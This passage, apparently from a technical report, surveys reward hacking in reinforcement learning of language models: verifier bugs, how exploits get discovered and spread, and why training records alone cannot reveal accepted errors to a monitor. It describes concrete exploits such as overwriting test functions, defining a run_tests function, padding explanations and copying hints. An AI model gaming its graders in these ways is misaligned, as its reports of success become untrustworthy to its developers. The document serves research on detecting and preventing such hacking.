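A better judge does not fix a gap in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding material is rewarded and adding errors is penalized only lightly. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it by changing the weights.

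### What LangSec researchers propose for model output

Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that securing systems built on language models is inherently a LangSec problem, because these systems increasingly pass the model's text to other software. In data they obtained from a company that routes requests to language models, about 21% of requests asked for structured output and about 33% involved tool calls. Developers usually write the parsers for this output piecemeal and run them without isolating them from the main application. The paper considers a person who manipulates a model into emitting harmful text and does not discuss a model trained against its own checker, but a parser that assumes nothing about its input would suit both cases.

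Their first proposal is stricter type contracts. A common method is to ask the model for a JSON object with, for example, a name and an age, then try to parse the reply and convert the result. Depending on the language, an invalid reply may cause an error or become an object with undefined fields. If a typing mistake makes a grader read a field that exists in neither the response nor the reference, the grader may compare two undefined values and find them equal. A strict contract would reject the response instead. Von Hippel and Miyazono would allow any kind of condition in a contract, and they cite a method that restricts the model, as it writes, to strings that a chosen automaton accepts. That method prevents malformed input but has no effect on well-formed wrong answers.

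They also suggest that a model could prove its own code correct. This would turn a coding task into a proof-checking task, with a kernel checking the proof, provided that someone writes a correct specification. In 2025, they called it an open question whether models could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. Requiring such proofs for reward would also remove the training signal on tasks where the policy can write correct code but cannot prove it correct.

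If neither approach is practical, they recommend a sandbox, such as a temporary copy of the database for a tool that runs queries. A sandbox is the natural choice for code because it limits what the program can do without requiring anyone to predict its behaviour.

None of the three proposals covers free prose. Their general advice is to state the desired properties formally and check them, which leaves as little as possible to a judge. Gaia2 gives a sense of how much this helps. On 450 hand-labelled agent runs, 99% of the runs that its mixed verifier passed were real successes. For a judge model that received all the actions and criteria at once, the figure was 53%. The agents in those runs had not trained against the verifier. When an agent did train against it, the agent exploited the text that the verifier still left to a judge.

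## Finding an exploit through reward alone

The agent that overwhelmed Gaia2's judge with template code learned to do so from scores, which are usually a policy's only access to its evaluator. Such a policy is like an attacker who can submit forms to a website but can't read the site's code. How much it finds depends on what each submission reveals and on what it was already likely to submit.

### What one query reveals

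Security testers often search for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many odd or malformed inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) sorts fuzzers into black-box, grey-box and white-box by how much they observe in each run. The table adds a policy in training and a person who has the source code.

| Searcher | What it observes | What a failed input teaches |
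|---|---|---|
| Black-box fuzzer | The program's output, or a crash | That this input didn't work |
| Policy in training | A reward, often just pass or fail | To write such responses less often, if others in the group passed |
| Grey-box fuzzer | Also partial information, such as which code ran | Whether the input reached new code |
| White-box fuzzer | The conditions the program tested along the way | How to change the input to take another path |
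| Person with the source code | The whole program, before sending anything | Which part of the code they misread |

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, estimates that the learner gets about one bit of signal per response, which indicates whether the response did better or worse than the group average. A pass-or-fail verdict can carry at most one bit. If one response in a thousand passes, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits, because nearly every verdict is a predictable failure.

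A fuzzer also needs a bug oracle, a program that checks whether a run broke the security policy. Many early fuzzers looked only for crashes. The learner has no equivalent, and Moya and colleagues prove limits on what anyone can detect or identify from a verifier's feedback alone. The lack of an oracle does not slow the learner, because training reinforces every pass, whether or not it came from an exploit.

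Training makes few queries by the standards of fuzzing. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates that one training run made 199,662 calls to the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A fuzzer running at a million strings a second, the speed assumed earlier for the toy maths grader, would send that many inputs in a fifth of a second.

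A language model makes much better guesses than a random generator. *Random Testing for Security* gives the standard example of what random inputs miss. If a branch runs only when a 32-bit number x equals 10, a random x reaches it about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries. A white-box fuzzer reads the condition and supplies the 10. A language model can't read the condition, but people write 10 far more often than 2,893,104,557, so the model does too.

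Better guesses may also matter over a long search. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which a searcher finds new vulnerabilities as a power law that falls over time. The exponent was between 2 and 4 for black-box fuzzers that mutate existing inputs, and about 0.4 for all the participants in a bug bounty programme combined. On those figures, once a search has run ten times as long, a fuzzer finds new bugs at no more than 1% of its earlier rate, and a crowd of people at about 40%. A policy probably falls somewhere in between, because it has learned from the writing of many people but training narrows the range of things it tries.

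### Policy gradients and attacks on classifiers

The usual way to train a neural network is to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score. That calculation is impossible if the score comes from pytest, which has no derivative. Policy-gradient methods get around the problem by differentiating only the policy. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and r(y) its reward. The average reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all responses. A change in the weights affects only π, and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). The gradient of the average reward is therefore

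E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ],

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. The training code can compute ∇ log π(y) because it has the policy's weights, and the reward enters as a plain number. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator. Nothing in it depends on how the evaluator works.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the same identity to attack image classifiers whose internals they couldn't see. Their aim was to alter a picture slightly so that the classifier would give it a label the attacker had chosen. The attack makes noisy copies of the picture x, sends them to the classifier, and reads off F, the probability it assigns to the chosen label. For n copies with random noise δ of scale σ, the estimated gradient is

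(1 / σn) × Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ).

Noise that raised the probability gets more weight in the sum, so the sum points towards changes that raise it. The attack moves the picture a little in that direction and repeats.

Against a standard classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, the median was 2.7 million and the success rate fell to 90%.

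The last case is closest to a pass-or-fail grader, and it required about 230 times as many queries as the first. Most changes to a picture of skiers leave the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which ones help. Ilyas and colleagues therefore began with a picture that already had the label they wanted, such as a photograph of a dog, and blended in the skiers step by step while keeping the label. They also used a measure of how well the label survived small random changes to the picture in place of the missing probability.

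Training by reward works similarly. Each verdict is pass or fail, but the share of a policy's responses that pass can rise gradually, and the gradient increases that share. The first trick also has a counterpart, since a policy can get better at a hack only once some of its responses pass.

The query counts from Ilyas and colleagues don't transfer to a policy trained on reward. Their attack had to produce a specific wrong label for a given picture while barely changing it, whereas a policy can use any response that passes. Their attack also starts over with each picture, but a policy stores what it finds in its weights, so a hack discovered on one problem can reappear on others.

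### Ray's test of buggy verifiers

Ray tested whether ordinary programming mistakes in a verifier are easy to find with this kind of access. He used three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, toy tool calls such as scheduling an event, and short Python functions such as reversing a string. For each, he wrote a verifier with deliberate bugs and a stricter one to serve as the reference. A fuzzer then generated responses by mutation, for instance by putting two contradictory answers in one solution or repeating a key in a tool call, and both verifiers judged the same responses.

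| Task | Bugs | Wrong responses per run | Share the buggy verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number anywhere, needs no final-answer marker, overlooks contradictions, allows a loose tolerance | 120 | 0.832 |
| Tool calls | Checks only that required keys exist, ignores extra fields and duplicate keys, extracts JSON from surrounding text | 500 | 0.869 |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests, accepts printed text in place of a returned value, has no proper timeout | 100 | 0.557 |

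The rates are averages over ten runs. The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong responses, though Ray points out that these verifiers are only a proxy for the truth and that zero errors on these cases doesn't mean zero errors everywhere. The buggy verifiers' rates are high partly because the fuzzer targeted their bugs, so they don't measure how often a wrong answer from a language model would pass.

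Ray then counted how many reward queries it took to find an exploit by drawing from a fixed pool of response templates. Two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. No trial found an exploit against the strict verifiers. If the draws were independent, these two-query success rates imply that about 76% of draws were exploits for maths and about 86% for tool calls. The pool consisted mostly of exploits, so the experiment shows that a learner will quickly notice a bug that most of its responses trigger. It does not estimate how long a policy would take to produce such a response itself.

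Ray's policy-gradient test has the same limitation. His policy was tabular, with one adjustable number for each template and no neural network. In each round it sampled templates, received rewards from the verifier, and adjusted the numbers using the score-function rule. After training on the buggy maths verifier, the average reward was 0.972, but the strict verifier accepted only 16.9% of the responses. For tool calls, the reward was 1.000 and the strict verifier accepted 17.8%. When the strict verifiers gave the reward, reward and correctness were equal by construction, at 0.906 for maths and 0.916 for tool calls. A simpler search that kept and mutated high-scoring templates gave similar results.

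Ray then replayed some of his cases on three public validators. The math-verify package accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths responses, all of which gave the right value in prose but lacked the required final-answer marker. Those are errors only if the marker is part of the task, and Ray describes the result as a mismatch with his stricter rules. A verifier built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the cases, compared with 90% for math-verify. The jsonschema package accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it failed to parse any of them, so this result doesn't show how well its checks work.

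The study used toy tasks, bugs that Ray inserted, and a fixed pool of templates, and it trained no language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains one on tasks built from executable rulebooks, which let a program determine exactly which decision is right and which of the model's stated reasons are relevant. It first measures how far each of seven degraded verifiers departs from the truth, then trains a 4-billion-parameter model against each one while the exact verifier scores every response. Rewards based only on the final decision reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving the model almost nothing more to learn from.

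### The barrier of discovery

Ray's templates were all in the pool from the start, but a language model has to write an exploit before training can reinforce it. If each response independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of a million responses contains it is about 63%, by the same calculation as for the 500 wrong answers earlier. With the 199,662 verifier calls of the Dafny run, the chance is about 18%. The model has practically no chance of producing a long crafted string this way. If an exploit needs 20 exact tokens in a row, and the model gives each a 1% chance, one response in 10^40 contains it.

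That calculation covers a single string, but many evaluators have bugs that a wide range of responses can trigger, and the probabilities of those responses add up. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy learned to fool a small fine-tuned verifier with either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text. Neither exploit required a precise string, yet the reward clearly diverged from the better judge's score only after about 450 training iterations.

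The chance of finding an exploit also depends on how many tasks it works on. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems in which the policy could cheat, for example by defining the function that tests its own code. At the default 256 samples per step, an average run on that loophole would draw about 57,000 samples, or about 57 for each of 992 problems if spread evenly. An exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per sample would turn up about 57 times if it worked on every problem, but would have only about a 6% chance of ever being sampled if it worked on just one. They also found that drawing more responses per prompt can make hacking dominant sooner, which they attribute to rare hacks turning up more often.

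Prime Intellect measured how a word's starting frequency affects how quickly a model learns to use it when rewarded. Its researchers asked a model with 1 billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Whisper" already appeared in 84% of stories before training. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 training steps to reach half of the stories, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run stopped at step 100.

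The data are too limited to support the post's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. All six starting frequencies in the post match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared in only one. The run drew 12,800 stories, so a word with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never have appeared. Prime Intellect lists a nonzero starting probability as one of its conditions for hacking, but a nonzero probability can still be too small for the hack to appear in any practical run.

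Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the barrier when they tried to produce reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, each with a hint in the problem text. They tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed weak tests.

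### What lowers the barrier

Partial reward can make an improbable exploit easier to find by letting the policy learn it one step at a time. Suppose an exploit takes three steps, each with a 1% chance, so all three occur together once in a million responses. If the evaluator rewards only the complete exploit, the policy needs about a million samples to find it. If it gives a small reward for each step, about 300 samples will find the first step with 95% probability. Training then makes that step common, and the search for the next one starts from there. Grey-box fuzzers benefit in the same way from recording which inputs reached new code.

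Partial reward is useful when a model rarely succeeds. In the Dafny run, the untrained model earned an average of only 0.022 on held-out problems, and a staged reward gave it a signal to learn from. But the model may learn the wrong thing, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* warns that the rising reward measured progress on the verifier's stages and not necessarily on the original tasks. Partial reward helps a policy find an exploit only if reaching the rewarded stages brings it closer to that exploit. For example, the 0.1 that Mistral's maths grader gives for correct layout doesn't help a policy attack the parser.

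Hints about the evaluator save the policy from guessing. Deng and colleagues used prompts that mention that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but they did not show the policy that function. To exploit the evaluator, the policy only has to define a function with the same name. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the policy took longer to hack the reward when the hint to the loophole was more complicated, but it eventually earned almost full reward in every condition.

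A model shown the complete grader code can see the exploit but may not be inclined to use it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a report of preliminary work that Anthropic published in January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave a model simple Python problems along with the code that would grade its answers. The code let a submission overwrite the test function, and its comments described the flaw, but the model tried to overwrite the function in only 0.02% of cases.

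The main experiment in that report tested whether reading about reward hacking makes a model more likely to do it. The researchers trained several models further on synthetic documents that describe Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking but contain no examples of it. The rate of attempts to overwrite the test rose from 0.02% to 0.09%. At 256 samples per step, that would move the first attempt from about step 20 to about step 4. On other tasks, where hacking meant things like exaggerating a phone's features in a review, the largest model's rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents describing a Claude that never hacks lowered that rate from 4.7% to 3.5%.

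One of the models showed no increase, and the training used a large amount of text on a single theme, about 150 million tokens. More realistic later training brought test overwriting back to zero or close to it. Reinforcement learning that rewards hacks would have the opposite effect. After training in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, all the models hacked more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned more about reward.

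An agent that can explore and remember may also discover a hack without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory carried between games and a planted way to access the hidden solution. The agents often found this exploit only after several games of wins and losses, then almost always used it again. A few games involve far fewer queries than a training run. Such an agent can inspect its surroundings and guess how they work, so it is closer to the person with the source code than to a black-box fuzzer.

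Models also differ in how often they try exploits without being asked. EleutherAI's researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, both models found about 35% of them. When it didn't, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25%, while the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5%. Since the Qwen model could find exploits when asked, its lower rate was mostly due to what it tended to try.

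A model doesn't seem to need deliberate reasoning about the grader to find its first exploits. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* fine-tuned a GPT-OSS model on exploits and tested it throughout training on kinds of exploit it hadn't seen. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the grader about three times in 10,000 attempts. Four of the more complicated kinds of exploit first appeared at step 25 or later. Of the 56 exploits sampled at step 15, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44 that share had fallen to 16.7%. A word search can miss intentions expressed in other terms, but the researchers also judged that the early exploits looked accidental.

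This interfered with their attempt to measure rare exploits before they became common. They started the model's reasoning with a few words about exploiting the grader, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated the exploit rate at three in a billion, about 100,000 times too low. It measured how often the model would set out to cheat, but most of the early exploits occurred when the model was trying to solve the problem.

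## How gradient updates spread an exploit once it is found

Once a policy has earned reward with an exploit, further training can make the exploit common or let it fade. Egashira and colleagues saw both outcomes in experiments with rewarded trigger phrases. Moya and colleagues work out which outcome occurs at a given moment in a simplified kind of training, and find that it depends on more than how often the verifier errs.

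### Hackable rewards

In 2022, Joar Skalse and co-authors defined a proxy reward, the reward used in training, as hackable if there are two policies where the second scores higher than the first on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Suppose a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer to a problem. A policy that gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise fails scores 0.6 on both rewards. Another policy that gives the accepted wrong answer 70% of the time and otherwise fails scores 0.7 with the verifier and 0 on the true reward, so the verifier's reward is hackable.

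If every conceivable policy counts, almost any verifier that accepts a wrong answer is hackable by this standard. The definition leaves open whether training would ever lead from the first policy to the second, so Moya and colleagues ask when a single training run passes through such a pair of policies.

Their verifier never changes, and it accepts every correct response. Each response is either correct, a hack (an accepted error), or rejected. If p is the chance that the verifier accepts a response and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, the policy is correct with probability p(1 − q). Training follows gradient flow, an idealisation in which the weights move smoothly, without sampling noise, in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Acceptance can't fall along such a path, so reward is rising whenever correctness falls. An earlier and a later policy from that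 part of the run then form a pair of the kind that Skalse and co-authors describe.

Correctness does not always fall when hacks make up a growing share of accepted outputs. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 30%, correctness rises from 40% to 42%. If the hacked share reaches 40% instead, correctness drops to 36%.

### The growth condition

Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and a rejected response. Moya and colleagues follow the log-odds z = ln(p_H / p_G), which rise exactly when the hacked share does. Let s_G be the gradient of ln p_G with respect to the policy's weights. It points in the direction that raises the probability of a correct response fastest, and s_H and s_N do the same for hacks and rejected responses. Under gradient flow, z changes at the rate

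p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

The first term in the brackets is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the weight change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses, and negative if it favours correct responses over hacks. The second term, hack bias, exists because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases.

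Both terms contain s_H − s_G, so if the weights that make hacks more likely are the same ones that make correct responses more likely, both terms vanish and the hacked share does not change. The factor p(1 − p) slows all change when nearly every response fails or nearly every response passes. The condition holds only for the current policy because the gradients shift as the weights change, so a share that is growing now may shrink later.

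### Two worked examples

Suppose the policy can give only three responses to a single prompt, one correct, one a hack and one that fails. Each has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Leakage is then −1 and |s_H − s_G|² is 2, so z changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Hacking spreads only if it is already the more common way to earn reward, because the gradient raises each accepted response's logit in proportion to how often the policy writes it. Let z be the hack's logit minus the honest solution's logit. If the verifier accepts half of the responses and 30% of those are hacks, z falls at a rate of 0.1. If 70% are hacks, z rises at the same rate.

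A newly found exploit is usually rare, so on an easy problem gradient updates would reinforce correct answers more than the exploit. But if the policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 500, two thirds of its rewarded responses are hacks, and the updates reinforce the exploit more.

The second example has no such threshold. The policy now chooses between approaches. It either attempts the problem honestly, which succeeds 20% of the time, or uses an exploit that always passes. Suppose also that training follows the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the policy's probabilities change and not how much its weights do. For a policy with one logit per approach, the log-odds of the exploit against an honest attempt then rise at a rate equal to the difference in average reward, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, however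 rare the exploit is. Starting from odds of 1 in 10,000, the two approaches become equally likely after

ln(10,000) / 0.8 ≈ 11.5

units of time. By then acceptance has tripled from 20% to 60%, and correctness has halved from 20% to 10%.

A unit of time here depends on the step size, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of training steps. With the ordinary gradient, the exploit would still become the more likely approach, but its log-odds would rise at 1.6 times the product of the two approaches' probabilities. That product is tiny at first, so reaching even odds would take about 6,260 units. Real training matches neither calculation exactly, because it estimates the gradient from sampled responses, usually normalises rewards within a group, and uses an optimizer that rescales the result again.

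The natural gradient explains the speed of the change in this example but not its direction. If it were applied to the three separate responses, the ratio of hacks to correct answers would stay the same, because both earn a reward of 1. The exploit gains on correct answers in the second example because correct answers and failures come from the same honest attempt, so an update that makes failures less likely also makes correct answers less likely. The example assumes that honest attempts never improve. If training raised their success rate to 60%, the exploit's odds would grow at half the rate.

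### When responses share weights

A language model produces all its responses from one set of weights, with no separate logit for each complete response, so an update that promotes one response changes the probability of many others. Moya and colleagues show how much this can matter with a simulated policy that has four weights. It faces eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses, and four numerical features describe every response. On the feature that separates the two accepted groups, correct responses average −1 and hacks average +1. The researchers varied only the average of the rejected responses on that feature.

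| Setting | Leakage | Hack bias | Hacked share grows if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate responses | −1 | 2q | q is above 1/2 |
| Honest attempt or exploit, ordinary gradient | 0 | 2q | q is above 0 |
| Simulated policy, rejected responses at 0.5 | −3 | 4q | q is above 3/4 |
| Simulated policy, rejected responses at −0.5 | −1 | 4q | q is above 1/4 |
| Simulated policy, rejected responses at −1.5 | +1 | 4q | always |

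The values for the simulated policy are those at the start of training. Each run began with the verifier accepting two thirds of responses, of which 30% were hacks. With rejected responses at 0.5, closer to the hacks, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. At −0.5, correctness rose for a while and then fell as acceptance kept rising. At −1.5, correctness rose only briefly before it began to fall. All three runs had the same verifier and the same initial mix of responses, so counting accepted errors at the start could not have distinguished them.

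Training moves the policy away from responses the verifier rejects and from others that resemble them, whether those are hacks or correct solutions. In coding, a failed honest attempt probably looks more like a working program than like a trick that ends the tests early. On many coding tasks, rejecting failed attempts would therefore tend to move the policy away from correct solutions more than from hacks, though nobody has measured these gradients for a large coding model.

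The starting share of hacked responses also matters. With rejected responses scored −0.5, a run that started with a 10% hacked share improved in both acceptance and correctness, while one that started at 50% lost correctness from the beginning. Moya and colleagues found the same patterns when they replaced the four weights with a small neural network.

### A verifier that checks two digits

They then tried a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak verifier. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits, so the answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with a correct final pair and a wrong beginning, so a model can pass by copying the hint without doing the task.

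The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, of which 30% solved the task, 30% copied the hint and 40% got the last digit wrong. Then they trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using only 320 responses per run. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, the share of hacked responses rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Results changed in the same direction in all five runs, which used different random seeds. A different mixture of demonstrations gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

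This shows that the effect still occurs with sampled responses and an ordinary optimizer. It doesn't show that a rare hack would take over, because the researchers had taught the model the hack beforehand and it already made up more than half of the accepted responses. Even in the example with three separate responses, we would expect a hack with that share to become more frequent.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

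The leaky tests described earlier come from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study in which nobody planted a hack. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One group of runs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the design and the criteria before seeing the results.

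The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On held-out problems, where both groups were graded with the larger test sets, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the damage small.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, and that share rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.57% of them to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, inputs the task didn't allow, differences of convention or time limits.

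Training had an opportunity to spread the errors. In 11.9% of the groups where some program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the larger set, so the updates reinforced only faulty programs. Yet their share didn't grow. Zhang attributes this to the original tests selecting mistakes the model was already making. Samples from the untrained models support this explanation. Zhang examined eleven cases where a task kept producing the same wrong output. In nine, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

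The growth condition suggests why. In the case that produced the most errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate hacking. They were ordinary attempts with bugs. An update that makes such a program more likely probably makes correct programs more likely by about the same amount, in which case s_H − s_G is close to zero and neither term has much effect. There may also have been too little repetition, since Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 responses per run, so each task came up only about three times.

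Zhang tested the second possibility by running two other model families for 800 steps, and the measure of growth did not rise significantly in any of the 12 runs. For one family, this is good evidence that the measure did not rise, since the test would probably have caught a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For the other, the evidence is weak, because the test would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. The longer runs used the same 250 tasks, and all the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

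The one sign of harm was that, on held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the first model did 1.60 points better when it had trained on the larger test sets. But Zhang looked for this only after seeing the data, and a second model family showed a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

Zhang compares the flat error share with a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues, in which wrong answers multiply only if the verifier accepts them more often than it accepts right ones. The original MBPP tests accept wrong answers much less often than right ones. The two-digit verifier also accepted wrong answers less often at the start of training, about 56% of them compared with all of the right ones, but hacking still took over.

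### Explanations with an exact standard

The larger MBPP tests were also an imperfect standard. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids that problem by using executable rulebooks. Each rulebook allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, which have 124,416 possible combinations. A program can find every minimal set of features that determines a given decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing features, and the exact reward depends on how many of the cited features matter and how many of the necessary ones it cites.

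All runs started from the same fine-tuned model, whose explanations scored 0.731 on rulebooks it had not seen. After 150 steps with the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. Two other runs used a weaker verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so this check never penalises padding. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one of these runs and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first, the weak verifier's score on held-out explanations reached 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. The second run's exact score ended at 0.639. Both exact scores fell by less than 0.1 from the starting point, so most of the gap between these runs and those trained with the exact reward comes from the improvement they missed.

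A verifier that rewarded coverage of necessary features, with no penalty for extra ones, gave a similar result. Its score reached 0.974, while the exact score ended at 0.692.

Other faulty verifiers did little or no harm:

- One whose copy of the rulebook lacked a rule produced scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as the exact reward.
- One that could not tell related features apart produced 0.844 and 0.806. The second figure was slightly worse than the researchers had predicted.
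- A language-model judge produced 0.865, although the researchers had expected the policy to hack it because its scores were too generous at the outset.

These verifiers often gave the wrong score but seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one. Group-based training mostly uses the ranking. In the researchers' tests before training, the sufficiency check ranked the worse of two explanations higher about 21% of the time, and the verifier that confused related features did so about 3% of the time.

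A verifier that checked only the final decision preferred the worse explanation about half the time, no better than chance. It did less damage than the sufficiency check, with a final score of 0.714, because its reward reached the maximum so early that the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The factor p(1 − p) in the growth condition has the same effect, because it reaches zero when everything passes.

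The researchers rebuilt the training code in a different framework and varied the model, the numerical precision and other settings. The sufficiency check did worse than the exact reward in all ten of these runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The gap was smaller than in the original runs, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. For one model, the gap was 0.017 after a short initial fine-tuning and 0.087 after a longer one, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit the flaw.

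Padding and copying a hint work on any prompt, while a bug in one short Python program usually helps on only one task. This is probably the main reason hacking grew in two of these studies but not in the third, though the studies also differ in model, task and length of training.

### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal accepted errors

Each of the three studies measured hacking with information that the policy's reward did not contain. Moya and colleagues prove that such information is necessary even for a monitor that sees the complete training record, including every prompt, response and verdict, the policy's weights, and anything computed from these.

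Suppose training starts with the same verifier, weights and random numbers in two possible worlds. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first world, but some accepted responses are wrong in the second. The policy receives the same first prompt in both worlds and writes the same response. The verifier has no access to the truth, so it returns the same verdict, and the weights change in the same way. Every later step is identical for the same reason, so the two training records match exactly.

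A monitor that reads only this record must reach the same conclusion in both worlds. An alarm would be false in the first world, and silence would miss the hacks in the second. Randomizing the monitor doesn't help, because its chance of catching the hacks would equal its chance of a false alarm. A longer record doesn't help either, because the same argument applies at every step.

If the task in the two-digit experiment had required only the last two digits, the record would have been identical, but the 99.4% acceptance rate would have meant 99.4% correctness. A sudden jump in reward is ambiguous in the same way, because a policy can produce one by discovering either a better method or an exploit.

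Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help a monitor identify them. If some accepted responses are labeled correct and the rest wrong, swapping every label produces a second labeling that also contains hacks and fits the record. The two labelings disagree about every accepted response, so for any particular response, a monitor's guess is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

Because of the same swap, no adjustment to training is guaranteed to make hacks rarer while preserving correct responses. An adjustment that does both under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other. This applies to common precautions such as keeping the policy close to its starting point, which limits how far hacking can spread but can't ensure that it declines.

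The proof assumes that nothing outside the record rules out either labelling, so a monitor with knowledge from outside the record can still succeed on a particular task. Anyone who reads the two-digit prompts can see that they ask for twelve digits, and can therefore tell which world the run was in. Checking a sample of accepted responses against the real task provides the same kind of knowledge.

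## How a trained policy differs from a human attacker

A developer can find out which accepted responses are hacks by checking them against the real task, but that check doesn't show whether the policy was trying to hack. The question rarely comes up with human intruders, since people seldom break into a system by accident. With a policy, the answer affects what the developer should expect after fixing the flaw that a hack exploited. A policy that was trying to beat the evaluator will look for another flaw, while a habit that happened to earn reward may die out.

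### Six points of comparison

| | Human attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exists before the attack, such as money or secrets | Need not exist, and if one forms, the reward shapes it |
| Knowledge of the target | Research and probing | Earlier training on text, the prompt, the sandbox, past rewards |
| Planning | Before and during the attack | Only within a trajectory, since the training rule plans nothing |
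| Persistence | Until boredom, cost or arrest | Until the developer stops training |
| Memory of past exploits | Experience, notes, shared tools | Weights, plus any files or messages it can reread |
| Who controls the attacker | Nobody on the defending side | The developer |

A human attacker such as a burglar wants money before choosing a target, and better security doesn't remove that motive. A trained policy's interest in its evaluator, if it has any, probably comes from the reward. So a developer who repairs an evaluator during training blocks the hack and also stops the updates that were making it more common.

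*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a main system and a "helper" system used to train or check it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper directly supplies the training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its training objective is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool for inspecting the network's internals. A reward evaluator directly supplies the training signal, so it is among the most exposed helpers.

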